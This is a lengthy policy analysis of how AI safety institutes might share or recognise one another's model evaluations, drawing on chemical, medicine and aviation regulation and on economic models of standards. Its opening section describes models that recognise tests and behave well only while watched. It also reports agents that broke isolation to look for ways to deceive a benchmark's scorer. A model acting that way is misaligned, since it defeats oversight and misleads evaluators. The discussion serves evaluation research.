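A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by training it on similar tasks. This is good if the model also becomes safer outside the test. Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", and a model trained to resist many kinds of prompt injection should be harder to hijack. Tuning does harm when only the score improves. Some smartphones, for example, run faster when they detect a common benchmark, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated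 Strategic Behaviour*. The more attention buyers and regulators give to one score, the more a developer gains from improving that score alone.

Sometimes the models themselves try to get around the test. In the July 2026 incident that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Faisal reports that they were looking for ways to deceive a cyber benchmark's automatic scorer.

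A model that can recognise a test could also behave well only while it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues show how much this matters with a hypothetical coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, it writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. A misaligned model would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all (0.99 to the power of 1,000), so the company seems to have good reason to trust the assistant.

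But a misaligned model that recognises every test, and behaves well in all of them, is certain to pass. The company would learn nothing from the result, and the chance of misalignment would still be 50%. Over 10,000 real tasks, such a model would write insecure code about 100 times. On the same assumptions, even a misaligned model that recognised only nine tests in ten would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000. After a pass, the company should still put the chance of misalignment at 27%.

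Models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the alignment tests can show, and the Network saw signs of the same problem in its agent exercise. A widely used test is probably easier to recognise than an obscure one, because more papers and web pages describe it. If a model recognises a shared test, every institute that uses it gets a misleading result.

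### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

Keeping the questions secret slows leakage and makes tuning harder, but it also means fewer people can find mistakes. Canada's institute caught the flaw in the Network's prompt about *The Waste Land*, but when a tester keeps its prompts secret, only the reviewers it chooses can find such errors.

There are several compromises:

| What the tester publishes | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
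|---|---|---|
| Everything | Check every question and run the test themselves | The test leaks soonest |
| Some of the questions | Check a sample, and look for signs of leakage | The hidden questions may differ from the published ones |
| Results and methods only | Compare models | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Nothing, but trusted institutes get the full test | Rely on those institutes' opinion | Everyone else has to take the result on trust |

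Scale AI's *Fortress* tests safeguards with more than 1,010 hostile prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and 500 of these are public. If a new model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones. Scale AI also pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one, so a developer can't get a good result overall by making its model refuse everything.

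Some tests need to stay secret even if leakage isn't a concern. A good test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may need an answer key, and the key could help an attacker. A working jailbreak could too. If a test contains classified information, only people with the required clearance can see it, so most foreign institutes would have to rely on a summary.

Such a test can still get some outside scrutiny. A government could let a cleared expert from another country study it and publish conclusions, as Anthropic lets its evaluators do with its confidential material. The government could also publish the number of tasks, the qualifications of the people who wrote them and the judges' error rate. Once it retires a test, it could release the harmless questions so others can check the old scores.

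### A simulation of public and withheld benchmarks

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how withholding benchmarks could affect a whole market. The Stanford-led team modeled six AI developers, a tester, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds per run. Language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, and fixed rules made them in the others.

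Each simulated developer had a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each of the 13 benchmarks gave these six abilities different weights, and a developer's score was the weighted total plus some random error. Customers' satisfaction depended on the developer's true abilities, weighted by what those customers needed. The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best.

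When the tester withheld every benchmark instead of publishing them all, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten of the main runs in which language models made the decisions.

The gap widened because the withheld versions weighted the six abilities a little differently. The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tested knowledge, but its withheld version gave more credit for reasoning, in which the developers had invested more. Suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. It would score 60.5 on a public test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and 66.5 on a withheld test that is 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, without being any better at medicine.

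Dave and colleagues checked this explanation by withholding the benchmarks without changing their weights, and the consistent pattern disappeared. The result also depends on which other benchmarks are in use. When the simulation started with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules.

A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions and which of them matter, but not how common or large the effect is in the real world. The researchers set the weights themselves and built in the difference between public and withheld versions, so they have not shown that real withheld tests differ in this way. They present their results as hypotheses. They also measured customer satisfaction, which is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and left out the internal capability tests that developers use in their safety frameworks.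 When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction.

Still, the simulation suggests a check for any tester that keeps some questions secret. The tester could run both the public and the secret questions on models trained before the public set came out. Those models can't have seen either set, so a consistent difference between their two scores would mean that the sets differ in difficulty or measure different abilities.

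### A common core with independent tests

Institutes could all run a small common core of identical tasks, with the same settings and scoring, and spend the rest of their budgets on tests of their own. The common core would make models comparable and help to expose faults in any one institute's set-up.

The follow-up by Singapore and South Korea, in which each institute also ran the other's scenarios, came close to this design. But both institutes used the same AI judge, which could have made the same mistake in both sets of results. In a more independent design, the institutes would agree on the threat, then write their tasks separately, in different languages where possible, and use judges from different developers. They would not see one another's tasks until they had all the results.

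Gray Swan combines its fixed benchmarks with public contests in which people invent their own attacks. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to bypass the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, which fits its poor score for prompt injection. But Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks, so the two results aren't fully independent.

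Independent tests will often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but those meant to measure the same safety concept did not. This may be because safety has many aspects. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that agent-safety benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. The names can also be misleading. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) found that "safety score" can mean anything from not leaking information to a weighted mark for medical safety. This is a good reason to follow the Network's principle of reporting each evaluation separately rather than averaging the scores.

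Institutes could also estimate how independent their tests are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. Institutes could do something similar with models in which they have planted flaws. If two tests each miss 10 of 50 planted flaws, and only two of the missed flaws are the same, the tests' errors are uncorrelated. If six are the same, the correlation is 0.5, and the institutes would probably gain more from a new kind of test than from running either one again.

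## What chemicals, medicines and aircraft show about accepting foreign tests

Independent tests cost money, and repeating another country's work adds little if the first tester did it well. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft have dealt with this problem for decades. Chemicals regulators accept foreign test data, medicines regulators rely on foreign assessments of the data, and aviation authorities used to come close to accepting foreign approvals themselves.

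### The OECD's system for chemicals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each member to accept chemical safety data from any other member if the laboratory followed two sets of common rules.

The first set, the Test Guidelines, contains more than 160 agreed methods for measuring properties such as toxicity, breakdown in the environment and pesticide residues in food. The second, the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, covers how a laboratory plans, carries out and records a study. Every study has a written plan and a director responsible for the study. Quality assurance staff who take no part in the study check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory archives its raw data so that an inspector can audit the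 result long afterwards. The OECD has amended the Test Guidelines almost every year, but its laboratory principles date from 1997. They have lasted because they apply to the testing process, whatever scientific method a study uses.

Governments wanted these principles because some had discovered in the 1970s that laboratories were submitting fraudulent studies, according to OECD (2015). Each country's inspectors now visit its laboratories and audit studies at random. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries watch the local inspectors carry out a full inspection. A Japanese regulator can therefore trust a German laboratory without visiting it.

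Countries outside the OECD can join its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in stages. A newcomer must first accept other countries' data, but they can refuse its data until foreign inspectors have approved its inspection programme. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* lists seven countries that have completed the process, including Brazil, India and Thailand. Under the same rule, an AI institute that had never run a model could use the others' results immediately, but they would not have to accept its results until it had shown that it could test properly.

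A government that receives a valid study can't ask the company to repeat it. It can still ask for different tests if it needs more information, interpret the results for itself and keep the chemical off the market. Carregal Romero (2025) explains in *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools* that the duty to accept data doesn't extend to other countries' conclusions about how hazardous a chemical is, although a country may choose to adopt them.

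OECD countries considered accepting one another's approvals of new chemicals. According to Doa and Schweer, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund in August 2026, the countries gave up the idea because these decisions depend too much on each country's laws and on how people there are exposed to the chemical. The fund is an advocacy group that opposes a plan to make the US rely more on foreign approvals, so it has an interest in this account, but the reasoning is sound. A solvent that is safe in one country's sealed factories could be dangerous in another country where people clean floors with it.

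### How the OECD estimated the savings

The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* page says that the system saves around €410 million a year. This appears to be an estimate from 2019 adjusted for inflation, not a new study. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives the original calculation:

| Source of saving or cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Fewer tests on new pesticides | 206.9 |
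| Fewer tests on new biocides, such as disinfectants | 61.3 |
| Fewer tests on new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Fewer tests on existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and government reviews | 4.2 |
| Cost of running the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

The largest figure, a saving of €206.9 million on new pesticides, comes from multiplying a few survey results. About 11 new pesticides reach the market each year, and testing one costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million for all 11. Companies sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, and without the system, 2.5 of those would demand more tests. The OECD assumed that each would reject 35% of the existing data. The saving is therefore 2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million.

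The 35% is the least reliable number here, because it came from a survey asking companies what would happen without the system. The OECD considers it conservative, since countries would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. If the true share were 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million. If every region demanded a complete new set of tests, it would rise to €591 million. The system clearly saves a lot of money, but the amount can't be estimated precisely. Estimates from different years also aren't directly comparable, since the 2019 study was the first to include biocides.

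Almost 99% of the gross saving comes from doing fewer tests, which didn't require governments to give up their own decisions. Governments also save some work by reading each other's reviews. Reviewing a new pesticide takes a government almost two person-years, and officials estimated that using another country's report in the common format saves about half of that.

AI institutes would save less on each test. Twelve runs of Zero Energy cost about $2,000, compared with €21.5 million for a pesticide. Repeating a finished AI test mainly uses up skilled staff time and the few days of access that a developer allows before release. Uplift studies are an expensive exception, but the OECD's laboratory principles don't cover studies on human subjects and so offer no ready model for sharing uplift results.

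### The UK's shortcut for medicines

Medicines regulators often go further and use a foreign regulator's assessment as well as the data. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has done this since January 2024 under its International Recognition Procedure. A company that has approval from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States, among others, can ask the MHRA to take that approval into account.

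Despite its name, the procedure is a form of reliance. Under the MHRA's guidance, *International Recognition Procedure*, the agency does a targeted assessment and can reject an application if the evidence isn't good enough. The assessment takes 60 days on the faster route (Recognition A) and 110 on the slower one (Recognition B), compared with 210 days on the ordinary national timetable. An application has to take the slower route if, for example, the medicine is the first of its kind, the manufacturing process has changed substantially, or there are newer clinical data than the foreign regulator saw.

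The company has to give the MHRA every version of the foreign regulator's assessment report. It must also disclose whether any other regulator on the list has refused the medicine, so it can't show the MHRA only the favourable decision. The MHRA accepts an approval only if the foreign regulator did its own full review rather than relying on another regulator's approval. Otherwise, a dozen approvals could all depend on one assessment.

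The procedure seems to work well for familiar medicines. Pharmacy Business reports a survey by Medicines UK, which represents makers of generic drugs. The survey found that 85% of recognition applications based on EU approval finished in under three months, while 90% of applications for new products on the national route finished within 12 months. EU approvals are also more likely than American or Canadian ones to qualify for the 60-day route, according to *UK's International Recognition Procedure* in the Pink Sheet.

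The evidence for new medicines is much weaker. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, covers the procedure's first 16 months, when the MHRA decided 456 applications. Fourteen new active substances went through the slower route and took an average of 184 days to review. Eleven had reached the EU market first. The other three, which relied on American or Canadian approvals, reached Britain before the EU.

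The MHRA decided 99% of recognition applications on time (MHRA, 2025), even though those on the 110-day timetable took an average of 184 days, probably because the timetable stops for up to 60 days while a company answers questions. Even so, the 110-day route may not save any time over a national review. The median new active substance on the national route took only 86 days in September (MHRA, 2026). One month's median isn't strictly comparable with a 16-month average, and the MHRA may have become faster since 2025, but a regulator with enough staff can evidently do its own review quickly.

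A new frontier model is more like a first-of-its-kind medicine than a generic. Its developer may have changed it since the first test, and newer results may have appeared. Regulators that followed the MHRA's approach would therefore save the most time on small updates to models they already knew, and less on the models that worry people most.

### Thalidomide and the reviewer who refused

Thalidomide is the best-known argument for keeping an independent reviewer. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a month earlier.

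Under the law then, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After reading a letter in the British Medical Journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug, she also asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell didn't have.

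In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, from samples Merrell had given doctors or pills people had obtained abroad. Canada had approved the drug and left it on sale until March 1962, about three months after the West German withdrawal.

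When thalidomide went on sale in West Germany and Britain, neither country required companies to prove a new drug's safety to the government first. The case therefore isn't quite an example of one regulator wrongly trusting another, because there was no foreign assessment worth relying on. Under the MHRA's current rules, West German sales would not count toward approval. But if Kelsey had treated the drug's popularity abroad as evidence of safety, many more American children would have been harmed.

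Kelsey noticed that the evidence was inadequate, and she had the power to keep the drug off the market until the evidence improved. She didn't run a test or discover the birth defects herself. An AI institute with few staff and little computing power could also read a developer's report and ask for what is missing, but most institutes have no power to keep a model off the market until the developer provides it.

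Independent review can also harm patients by delaying good drugs or keeping them off the market. Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 study of that law, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Even so, regulators may give too little weight to deaths caused by delay, because patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to count than children harmed by a bad one.

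### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators trusted each other more in aviation than in chemicals or medicines. The authority in a manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and foreign authorities then "validate" the certificate. They check new features and points where their own rules differ, and accept most of the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month.

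The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' input. It acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Neither crew could regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Several investigations found that the FAA had certified the aircraft without properly understanding MCAS. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the safety assessment it first gave the FAA described the weaker version. In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as a complete function that the FAA could evaluate. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the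 panel thought some of them were under undue pressure.

A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an MCAS failure within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the FAA this result.

A foreign authority that accepted the certificate was relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. The MHRA forbids this kind of chain for medicines. A foreign reviewer who read only the FAA's file would probably have missed the problem too, because the file was incomplete. Brazil's aviation agency noticed MCAS and listed it among the changes that pilots had to learn about, but still approved the aircraft.

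Foreign authorities stopped relying on the FAA within days of the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed the flight controls more broadly, and ran its own test flights. It let the MAX fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and allowed pilots to silence a distracting stall warning, which the FAA had not. Canada also ran its own tests and made a similar change. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

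Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would get more involved in reviewing American designs and do more of its own safety assessments. European and American authorities still use each other's work, but EASA decides for itself which critical systems to examine closely.

An AI institute that tests a model before release could make the FAA's mistake if the developer keeps training it afterwards. A foreign government that relied on the institute's report would repeat the mistake. The developer should therefore have to disclose any later change that could affect the result.

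### Where frontier AI fits

| | Chemicals | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the product | The same substance everywhere | Fixed composition; regulators review manufacturing changes | MCAS changed during development | A saved version is fixed, but the product around it changes often |
| Maturity of the tests | More than 160 agreed methods | Well established, with less experience of new kinds of drug | Strong for structures and engines, weaker for pilots' reactions to software | Few agreed methods, and scores depend heavily on the set-up |
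| Inspection of testers | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors check | The MHRA chooses which regulators to trust | The FAA supervised Boeing staff who did much of the checking | Early standards for evaluators, but no inspectors |
| Liability | Regulators can reject unreliable studies; fraud can be a crime | The licence holder has continuing legal duties | Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion | Mostly unsettled, with modest penalties under some state laws |

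Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition on stability. Two institutes with the same model weights have exact copies, whereas two laboratories' samples of a chemical can differ. But a model can become more capable when it gets new tools or a larger token limit, while a chemical's toxicity doesn't change in this way. The MHRA's faster route accepts approvals up to two years old, but a finding of that age that a model couldn't carry out a cyberattack would be close to worthless.

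AI safety tests are much less mature than chemical safety tests. The OECD can require countries to accept one another's chemical safety data because they agreed on the test methods first. AI institutes still get different scores from nominally similar tests, as the Network's joint exercises showed, so requiring governments to accept foreign results now would commit them to scores that depend partly on who ran the test. Some AI models can also recognise a test and could behave differently during it, which chemicals cannot do.

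Nobody inspects the testers either, but this would be the easiest condition to meet. Two or three people from other institutes could watch one evaluation from start to finish and audit a sample of old results, as the OECD's visiting inspectors do. This would show whether an institute keeps usable logs, reads transcripts for cheating and reports its own errors, though it wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

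Liability has a mixed record even in the older industries. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in January 2021, after the fatal crashes. The prospect of such payments may make companies more careful, but it doesn't help a foreign regulator find out which results are missing. A duty to disclose bad results and refusals by other regulators, like the one the MHRA imposes, is more useful to a regulator that has to decide now. Frontier developers rarely have such a duty to a foreign institute.

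Relying on foreign tests is also safer for a government that can act if the tests turn out to be wrong. Aviation authorities grounded the MAX within three days of the second crash, and a chemicals regulator can ban a substance that its neighbours allow. Most governments have no such power over a frontier model, and a ban at home would protect them only partly, because criminals abroad could still use the model to attack their hospitals and banks. A chemicals regulator can discount a foreign hazard finding if nobody in its country uses the substance. AI regulators will seldom be able to do the same, so they need one another's findings that a model is dangerous, even where they aren't ready to accept findings that a model is safe.

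## When common standards make people better or worse off

Governments can share what they know about a dangerous model and still disagree about how strict to be. A common standard saves testing costs and may prevent accidents, but some countries have to accept stricter or looser rules than they would have chosen. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how far countries' preferences differ, how much each set of tests costs and how much harm crosses borders.

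The four main options are separate standards, mutual recognition, a common minimum and full harmonisation. Under a common minimum, each country can be stricter than an agreed level but not laxer.

| | Separate standards | Mutual recognition | Common minimum | Full harmonisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cost | Highest, since every country runs its own tests | Lowest for developers, which need one approval | Lower if countries share the tests for the minimum | Low, with one set of tests |
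| Release delay | Depends on the slowest country a developer wants to enter | Depends on the fastest country | Everyone waits for the minimum tests; strict countries may wait longer | The same wait for everyone |
| Accidents | One country's tests may catch what another's miss | The weakest tests may decide what everyone uses | The minimum prevents the worst cases | One mistake affects every country |
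| Fit with local needs | Best | Poor for strict countries | Good, except for countries that wanted to be laxer | Worst for countries with unusual needs |
| Cross-border harm | Governments tend to ignore harm to foreigners | The same, and other countries can't keep the model out | Limited | Limited, if the common level is strict enough |

The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* describes a shift from complete harmonisation towards more flexible options such as mutual recognition. It also found that governments choose among these options without clearly understanding what each costs and achieves. Nobody has measured the costs and benefits for frontier AI either, but a small example with invented numbers can show which of them matter most.

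### Five countries with different preferences

Suppose five countries prefer AI testing at strictness levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. They may differ for good reasons. One country's hospitals may be especially vulnerable to cyberattack, while another may badly need cheap AI tutors. Running a testing regime imposes a loss of 4, including the loss from delay. A country that uses a regime also loses the square of the distance between the regime's level and its preferred level, so being three levels off means a loss of 9.

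The table shows the cheapest way to divide the countries among each number of regimes.

| Regimes | Who shares | Running cost | Loss from poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 and 5, at level 4.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 6, at level 5 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 and 4, at level 3; 5, 6 and 8, at about 6.3 | 8 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| 1 | All five, at level 5 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

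The cheapest choice here is for the three similar countries to share a regime and the other two to keep their own. Full harmonisation has the lowest running cost but is the most expensive choice overall.

More expensive tests strengthen the case for sharing. If each regime costs c, the total cost is c + 20 with one regime and 2c + 6.7 with two. One regime is therefore cheaper than two only when c exceeds about 13.3, over three times the cost in the example. One regime becomes cheaper than three once c exceeds 9, but at that cost two regimes are cheaper than either.

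The result also depends on how quickly the loss grows with distance. If being three levels off meant a loss of 3 instead of 9, a single regime would have a total loss of 12, lower than any alternative. Countries considering a common standard therefore need to know how much harm a poor fit would do. An inconvenient reporting template is a nuisance, but a rule that keeps a useful medical model out of a country with few doctors could lead to deaths.

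Mutual recognition does badly in this example if developers can choose where to get approval. They would all go to the country at level 2, and the others would have to accept its decisions. Even if the other four regimes closed to save money, the total would be 69, because the country that prefers level 8 would lose 36 by itself.

Recognising only the test data would work much better, provided the same tests could inform every country's decision. Suppose a regime costs 4 units, 3 for running tests and 1 for judging the results. Five countries that shared the tests but judged the results separately would spend 8 units in total and lose nothing from poor fit. The OECD's system for chemicals works roughly this way.

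### Harm that crosses borders

So far, each country's choice has affected only itself. Now suppose that any country below level 4 exposes each of the other four to accidents that do 3 units of harm. The country at level 2 then does 12 units of harm to the others, which raises the total for the three-regime arrangement from 14 to 26.

A common minimum at level 4 would prevent this harm. The arrangement with the lowest total cost that meets this minimum has two regimes. The countries that prefer 2, 4 and 5 share one at level 4, and those that prefer 6 and 8 share one at level 7. The total cost is 15, only 1 more than the lowest possible without the minimum, not counting the harm. A single regime at level 5 would also prevent the harm, but its total cost would be 24.

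The country that prefers level 2 may still object. If members of each group split their running costs equally, it would pay 1.3 and lose 4 from poor fit. That total of 5.3 is 1.3 more than it would pay for a regime of its own. The other four could easily compensate it from what they save.

A minimum is most useful when the laxest country causes most of the harm. This is likely with open-weight models, because anyone can download a model once a developer publishes it in one permissive country. If instead extra strictness in any country did the same amount of good abroad, all five countries should become stricter by the same amount, including the one already at 8, which a minimum alone would not achieve.

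Combining a minimum with mutual recognition risks making the minimum the standard for everyone. The EU combines the two for many goods by setting essential requirements and letting a product that is lawful in one member country enter the others. In the example, developers would get every approval from a country at the minimum of 4. The total would be 29, compared with 15 if strict countries could keep their own rules.

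### When recognition pulls standards down

Suppose a new safety test would cost American developers $100 million and prevent $300 million of damage worldwide, including $60 million in the United States. A US government that considered only American interests wouldn't require the test. Other countries would want the test because it would save them $240 million, but under mutual recognition they have promised to accept American approvals. Nobody requires the test, and the world is $200 million worse off.

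*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares recognition with national treatment, the World Trade Organization's rule that a country must treat foreign products no worse than its own. In the paper's model, two identical countries have one company each, and both companies sell in both countries. The companies can make a clean version of a product or a cheaper, dirty one that harms people in the country where customers use it.

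Under national treatment, each government sets one standard for everything sold in its own market. It requires the clean version too readily because it ignores the foreign company's profits. Under mutual recognition, each government sets the standard for its own company's sales in both markets. It requires the clean version too rarely because it wants the company to win business abroad and ignores the harm the product does there.

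One of the two mistakes can be much larger than the other. Suppose no customer would pay more than 1 for the product, and the clean version costs 0.1 more to make. Requiring the clean version would benefit the two countries combined once the dirty version causes about 0.13 of harm per unit. Costinot's equations imply that governments would start requiring the clean version when the harm reaches about 0.10 under national treatment, but only when it reaches about 0.30 under recognition.

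Recognition does not lower standards for every product. Neither government should require the clean version if the harm is small enough, and each will require it to protect its own citizens if the harm is large enough. A government that thought a model could start a pandemic at home would probably want it tested regardless of its trade agreements. The danger is greater when harms are moderate or mostly affect foreigners. Few countries host frontier developers, so most would be accepting another government's judgement of models that their citizens use.

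Costinot's results apply only partly to AI. In the model, a product harms only the country where people use it, but misuse of AI can harm people abroad. A government that sets rules for its own market may ignore harm abroad, so separate standards for AI could also be too lax.

*The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) is more favourable to recognition. In its basic model, a product affects only the person who buys it. Companies adapt designs to local tastes, but making very different versions is expensive. Governments are tempted to burden imports with awkward rules so that companies move production to their country. Recognition removes this temptation and leads to the best outcome for the two countries together, provided each government can approve one design for home sales and another for export.

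This result doesn't hold when a purchase affects other people. Grossman and colleagues found that countries then need to coordinate the details of their rules, even if the harm stays within each country. The best rules still aren't identical. They are somewhat more lenient for imports, because foreign companies pay more to adapt to local requirements.

Mutual recognition therefore suits features of an AI model that matter mainly to its user, such as how well it translates a novel. It is a poor choice for biological or cyber risks, where most victims would never have used the model.

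Technical formats are a separate case. Costinot found that recognition leads to too little standardisation when compatibility makes products more useful. *The (Limited) Role of Regulatory Harmonization in International Goods and Services Markets* generally favours tolerating regulatory differences, within legal limits, over harmonising them, but makes an exception for technical compatibility. A common format for test logs would fall under that exception.

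The savings from common formats and specifications can be large. *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) estimates that harmonised voluntary product standards contributed up to 13% of the growth in global trade, partly by sparing companies the cost of adapting products to each country.

### Choosing among private evaluators

Recognition can also lower standards among private evaluators. If a government accepts a certificate from any licensed evaluator, a developer has a reason to hire the most lenient one.

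*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government pays those regulators a reward. A good regulator has to spend more on staff and tools than a bad one. If the reward is a bounty for each unsafe company caught, regulators have little reason to become good, because companies that expect to be caught behave safely, and the regulator then earns nothing.

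Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. A regulator is then still paid when its reputation alone deters companies from behaving unsafely. However, the government would still need a capable institute of its own to discover what regulators missed. Very generous rewards also have a drawback, because they can support heavy regulation of systems that were never very dangerous.

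### How lobbying changes an agreement

Governments respond to pressure from producers, as well as the public good, when they negotiate standards. In *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, Maggi and Ossa (2023) studied agreements made under this pressure and found that whether they make people better or worse off depends on whether producers in different countries want the same thing.

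Producers in different countries usually want the same thing from an agreement on product standards. If several countries allow dirtier cars, carmakers everywhere can sell more, so they all lobby for looser rules. Maggi and Ossa found that an agreement on product standards deregulates too far if the lobbies are strong enough.

Producers in different countries disagree about rules for production. A factory owner, for example, wants loose pollution rules at home and strict ones for foreign competitors. When governments negotiate these rules together, the producers' lobbies partly offset one another, and strong lobbies can even lead to an agreement that tightens the rules and benefits the public. The working-paper version, *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020), adds that an agreement on production rules can still do harm when lobbies are moderately strong.

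For AI, a rule about which requests a model must refuse is a product standard, while a rule about securing model weights during training is closer to a production standard. American and Chinese developers might each welcome strict security rules for the other, but both would probably prefer looser rules on what they can sell. Governments that worry about lobbying might therefore do better to start with standards for security and internal testing. This assumes that the developers are rivals, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body together, so they could easily agree on rules that suit all three.

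Maggi and Ossa also leave out cross-border harm from products, and counting it would add to the benefits of an agreement. Their result is a reason to be wary of who influences the agreement's text, but a poor reason to reject common standards altogether.

Countries can end up with the same rules without any agreement. Maggi and Mrázová's *Harmonization...What Else?* finds that this can happen because meeting different rules is costly for companies, and that the result may be inefficient. International agreements might then be more useful for preserving differences than for removing them. The paper finds only limited support for the claim that corporate lobbying leads to harmful harmonisation. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law without a treaty, though this doesn't show whether different laws would have served them better.

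### Rules for developers and for companies that adapt their models

A common minimum also has to apply to the right companies. Many people use frontier models through specialist firms, which adapt them for work such as law or medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule that applies only to these firms can make the final product less safe.

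In their simplest model, a developer first invests in safety and a specialist then adds more. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's cost grows with the square of its contribution. The table gives an example in which revenue equals the final level of safety and each company gets half.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
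| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because it knows that the specialist will provide the full 0.49 rather than leave the market. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses almost all its profit.

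Rules that apply to both double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A legal requirement makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfiring. In Tsoy's model, several competing specialist firms negotiate fees with one developer, and the risk of accidents falls as the companies collect more data for safety training. A minimum for either the developer or the specialists never reduces total investment in safety, and it has no effect if it is below what the companies would do anyway.

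Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Backfiring is therefore possible, and regulators should check for it, but there is no evidence that it is common. Both models support including the developer in the rules. In Tsoy's model, the developer may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every specialist but it can't collect the full value in fees.

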